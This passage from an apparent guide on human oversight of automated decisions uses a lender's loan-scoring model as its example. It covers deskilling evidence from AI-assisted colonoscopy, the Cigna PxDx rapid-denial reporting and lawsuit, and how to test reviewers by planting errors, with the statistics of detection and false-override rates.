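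Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed. For example, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the rate and can't explain the decline. But the groups may also have differed in ways nobody recorded. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and it had too few examinations to analyse each doctor separately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review of clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI.

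Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
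|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. The results make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result reassuring, but doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years.

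The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention on days without AI, and recover once they stop expecting its help. This would still be a problem for the lender, because its officers will keep using the model.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says in Scientific American that there is no established remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The lender could give each officer ten old applications a month to decide without seeing the score. This takes two and a half hours, keeps the officer in practice, and shows over time whether their unaided judgement is getting worse. The EDPS also recommends periodic tests without the system.

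### When the review exists only on paper

Requiring reviewers to sign a file doesn't ensure that they read it. Plant managers used to try to keep operators attentive by having them write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, a large American health insurer. PxDx checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If the claim doesn't match, a company doctor signs the refusal. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse 50 claims.

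At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours. One doctor refused 121,000. Even working on nothing else for 42 eight-hour days, that doctor would have had only ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the patients had already received their care, so only payment was at stake.

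Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. Courthouse News reports that the judge dismissed three plaintiffs' legal claims because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their insurance claims. At that stage a judge considers only whether the legal claims are plausible, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

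The case has not yet been decided. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna asked the court for more time. Their proposed schedule would give them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action on behalf of other patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

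Whatever the courts decide, the reported facts suggest that the lender should check whether officers open the documents before deciding, how long they take, and whether they sign decisions in batches. It should also look at what managers reward. At Cigna, for example, doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

A low number of complaints would not be reassuring, because Cigna itself expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. A high success rate among those who do appeal is a warning sign. ProPublica reports that in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a different part of its business, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment and won about 80% of those appeals. This means about 16% of the refusals were overturned, and nobody knows how many of the others were wrong.

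Records of time and clicks can show that an officer barely reviewed a case, but they can't prove that a review works, because an officer may leave a file open during lunch, or read it slowly and still miss the error.

### Plant errors and count how many reviewers catch

Security staff who screen X-ray images already take a more direct test. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and shows the screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies in automated decisions too, as long as this harms neither the people affected nor the reviewers' performance. Anthropic used the same idea in its experiment with a dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers refused.

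The lender could run the test as follows:

1. Take past applications whose facts staff have verified, and agree on the right decision for each.
2. Plant an error in some of them. For example, enter the monthly salary as annual income, let the model refuse the loan, and leave the correct payslip in the file. Choose kinds of error that have come up in appeals and audits.
3. Mix these files with the officers' normal work, along with some verified files in which the model's decision is right. Tell officers that tests take place, but not when. Make sure that no test result can reach a real applicant.
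4. Count an error as caught only if the officer's action would have stopped the wrong decision. Gaube and colleagues stress that detecting an error reduces harm only if the intervention works.
5. Count how many right decisions the officers change.
6. Show officers their results, and repeat the test with new files every few months and after any change to the model.

Suppose officers catch 25 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 50%, but a different set of 50 would probably give a different result. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 37% to 63%. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, the lender needs roughly

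*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

planted errors. For a rate near 50% and a margin of five percentage points, that is about 385. At 50 a month, this would take nearly eight months.

The lender may not need that much precision. The table shows the results of the earlier cost formula at both ends of the interval, assuming that officers still change 2% of correct decisions.

| Detection rate | Result per case if officers review all 10,000 | Result per case if they review the 1,000 least certain |
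|---|---|---|
| 37% | −€19 | +€106 |
| 50% | −€8 | +€158 |
| 63% | +€2 | +€210 |

Selective review pays at every rate in the interval, so 50 planted errors are enough to justify it. The errors should be in files the model is uncertain about, since officers may find those harder than the rest. Reviewing every case pays only if the detection rate is above 60.5%. The test can't rule out a rate that high, but the lender could lose far more than it could gain from reviewing every case.

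The false override rate is harder to estimate precisely because it is small. If officers change one of 50 correct decisions, the estimate is 2%, but the interval runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. If they change 20 of 1,000, it runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. Even with this narrower interval and a detection rate of 50%, reviewing every case could result in anything from a gain of €5 to a loss of €29 per case.

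The lender needs planted errors mainly to measure detection, because a file with a missed error looks like any other that the officer agreed with. The lender doesn't have to plant a thousand right decisions as well, because every override leaves a record, and a colleague can check which of the month's overrides were wrong.

### Compare reviewers with care

If ten officers each get 50 planted errors and all have a true detection rate of 50%, the best will typically catch about 30 and the worst about 20. A manager who rewarded the best and retrained the worst would be responding to chance. To reliably distinguish an officer who catches 50% of errors from one who catches 60%, the lender would need nearly 400 planted errors for each officer.

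Giving every officer the same 50 files makes the comparison fairer, since nobody gets an easier set. It also shows whether officers miss the same errors. If two officers each catch 25 errors and together catch 37 or 38 different ones, their misses are roughly independent, and a second reader would catch many more errors. If together they catch only 26, a second reader would catch almost nothing new.

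To estimate an overall detection rate, however, the lender should give the officers different files. If ten officers all see the same 50 errors, the lender gets 500 results, but they depend heavily on which 50 errors it chose.

The same caution applies to changes over time. If the number caught falls from 25 to 22 the next month, this could easily be chance. A fall to 15 probably isn't, and the lender should find out what has changed.

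### Why the override rate is misleading

Many organisations already know how often their reviewers override the system, but that figure can't replace a test because it doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. The lender's officers would override 3.9% of all decisions if they reviewed every case. Somebody who overrode 3.9% of decisions at random, without reading anything, would have the same override rate.

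| In 10,000 decisions | Lender's officers | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 392 | 392 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 200 | 16 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 192 | 376 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 51% | 4% |
| Change in total errors | 8 fewer | 360 more |

The override rates are identical, but one reviewer slightly reduces errors and the other nearly doubles them.

A high rate of agreement is equally ambiguous. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Given this rate, the EDPS reasonably asks whether the officers were using their own judgement. They may have been, since the lender's officers would agree with the model in 96% of cases and still catch half of its errors.

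### What planted errors can miss

A test can include only errors that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge made the same point about simulators, which can't reproduce unknown faults. So the lender should also have staff use evidence from outside the file to investigate a random sample of decisions that officers agreed with. If they find a kind of error that the test doesn't include, they should add it.

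Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. An altered file might have an odd date or a familiar name, and officers who learn these signs will score well without getting better at their job.

Planting errors may make officers more alert than usual, which would change what the test measures. If a new model makes only 10 errors in 10,000 decisions, planting 50 more makes errors six times as common. This matters less if the lender keeps planting errors all year, because the extra alertness then becomes part of the safeguard.

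Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting the system. The lender can reduce this risk by revealing each planted error soon after the officer decides, and by reporting the model's real error rate separately. It should also track the false override rate, because officers who begin to suspect every file will catch more planted errors but also overturn more correct decisions.

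Some kinds of oversight need a different test. To test the person who monitors refusal rates, the lender could add a false rise in one district to their report and time how long they take to notice it. It could also rehearse a shutdown to find out whether that person can halt the refusals. Choices about values can't be tested by planting errors, because there is no agreed right answer to check them against.

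### What to do when reviewers fail the test

The lender should decide in advance what result would be good enough, since it will be tempting afterwards to accept whatever the officers achieved. If they fall short, it should first find out why. Suppose the records and a short conversation with each officer explain the 25 missed errors as follows:

- In 12 cases, the officer never opened the payslip.
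- In eight, the officer opened it but overlooked the figure.
- In five, the officer noticed the mismatch and let the refusal stand.

Showing the payslip beside the stated income should help the first group, and automatically comparing the two figures should help the second. More training would probably do little for the officers who noticed the error and kept quiet. The lender needs to ask them whether they thought they were allowed to override the model and what they expected to happen if they did. It should then repeat the test with new files, because a sensible redesign can still fail.

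If the redesigned review also fails, the lender can narrow what the system does. The model might approve small loans but no longer refuse anyone, and officers would decide the remaining applications without seeing a score. The lender should first test the officers on similar files, since they may make more errors alone than the model did.

Sometimes reviewers could not improve enough to meet the required error rate. Suppose a lender can accept wrong decisions in at most 2% of cases. The model is wrong in 4%, and officers who review every case change correct decisions to wrong ones in another 1.92%. To meet the limit, they would have to catch 98% of the model's errors. The lender would do better to improve the model, or to reduce false overrides by reviewing fewer cases.

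The EDPS goes further and says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the organisation should not put it into production until it has dealt with those risks. This rule is sound where errors are serious and reviewers miss many of them, but too strict for a system that reliably passes its difficult cases to people who handle them well, as the lender's system might.

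If the system is already running and neither redesign nor narrower use brings the errors within the limit, the named owner should withdraw it. Officers would then go back to deciding every application. The lender needs to test their decisions on the same verified files, because their errors may also exceed the limit.
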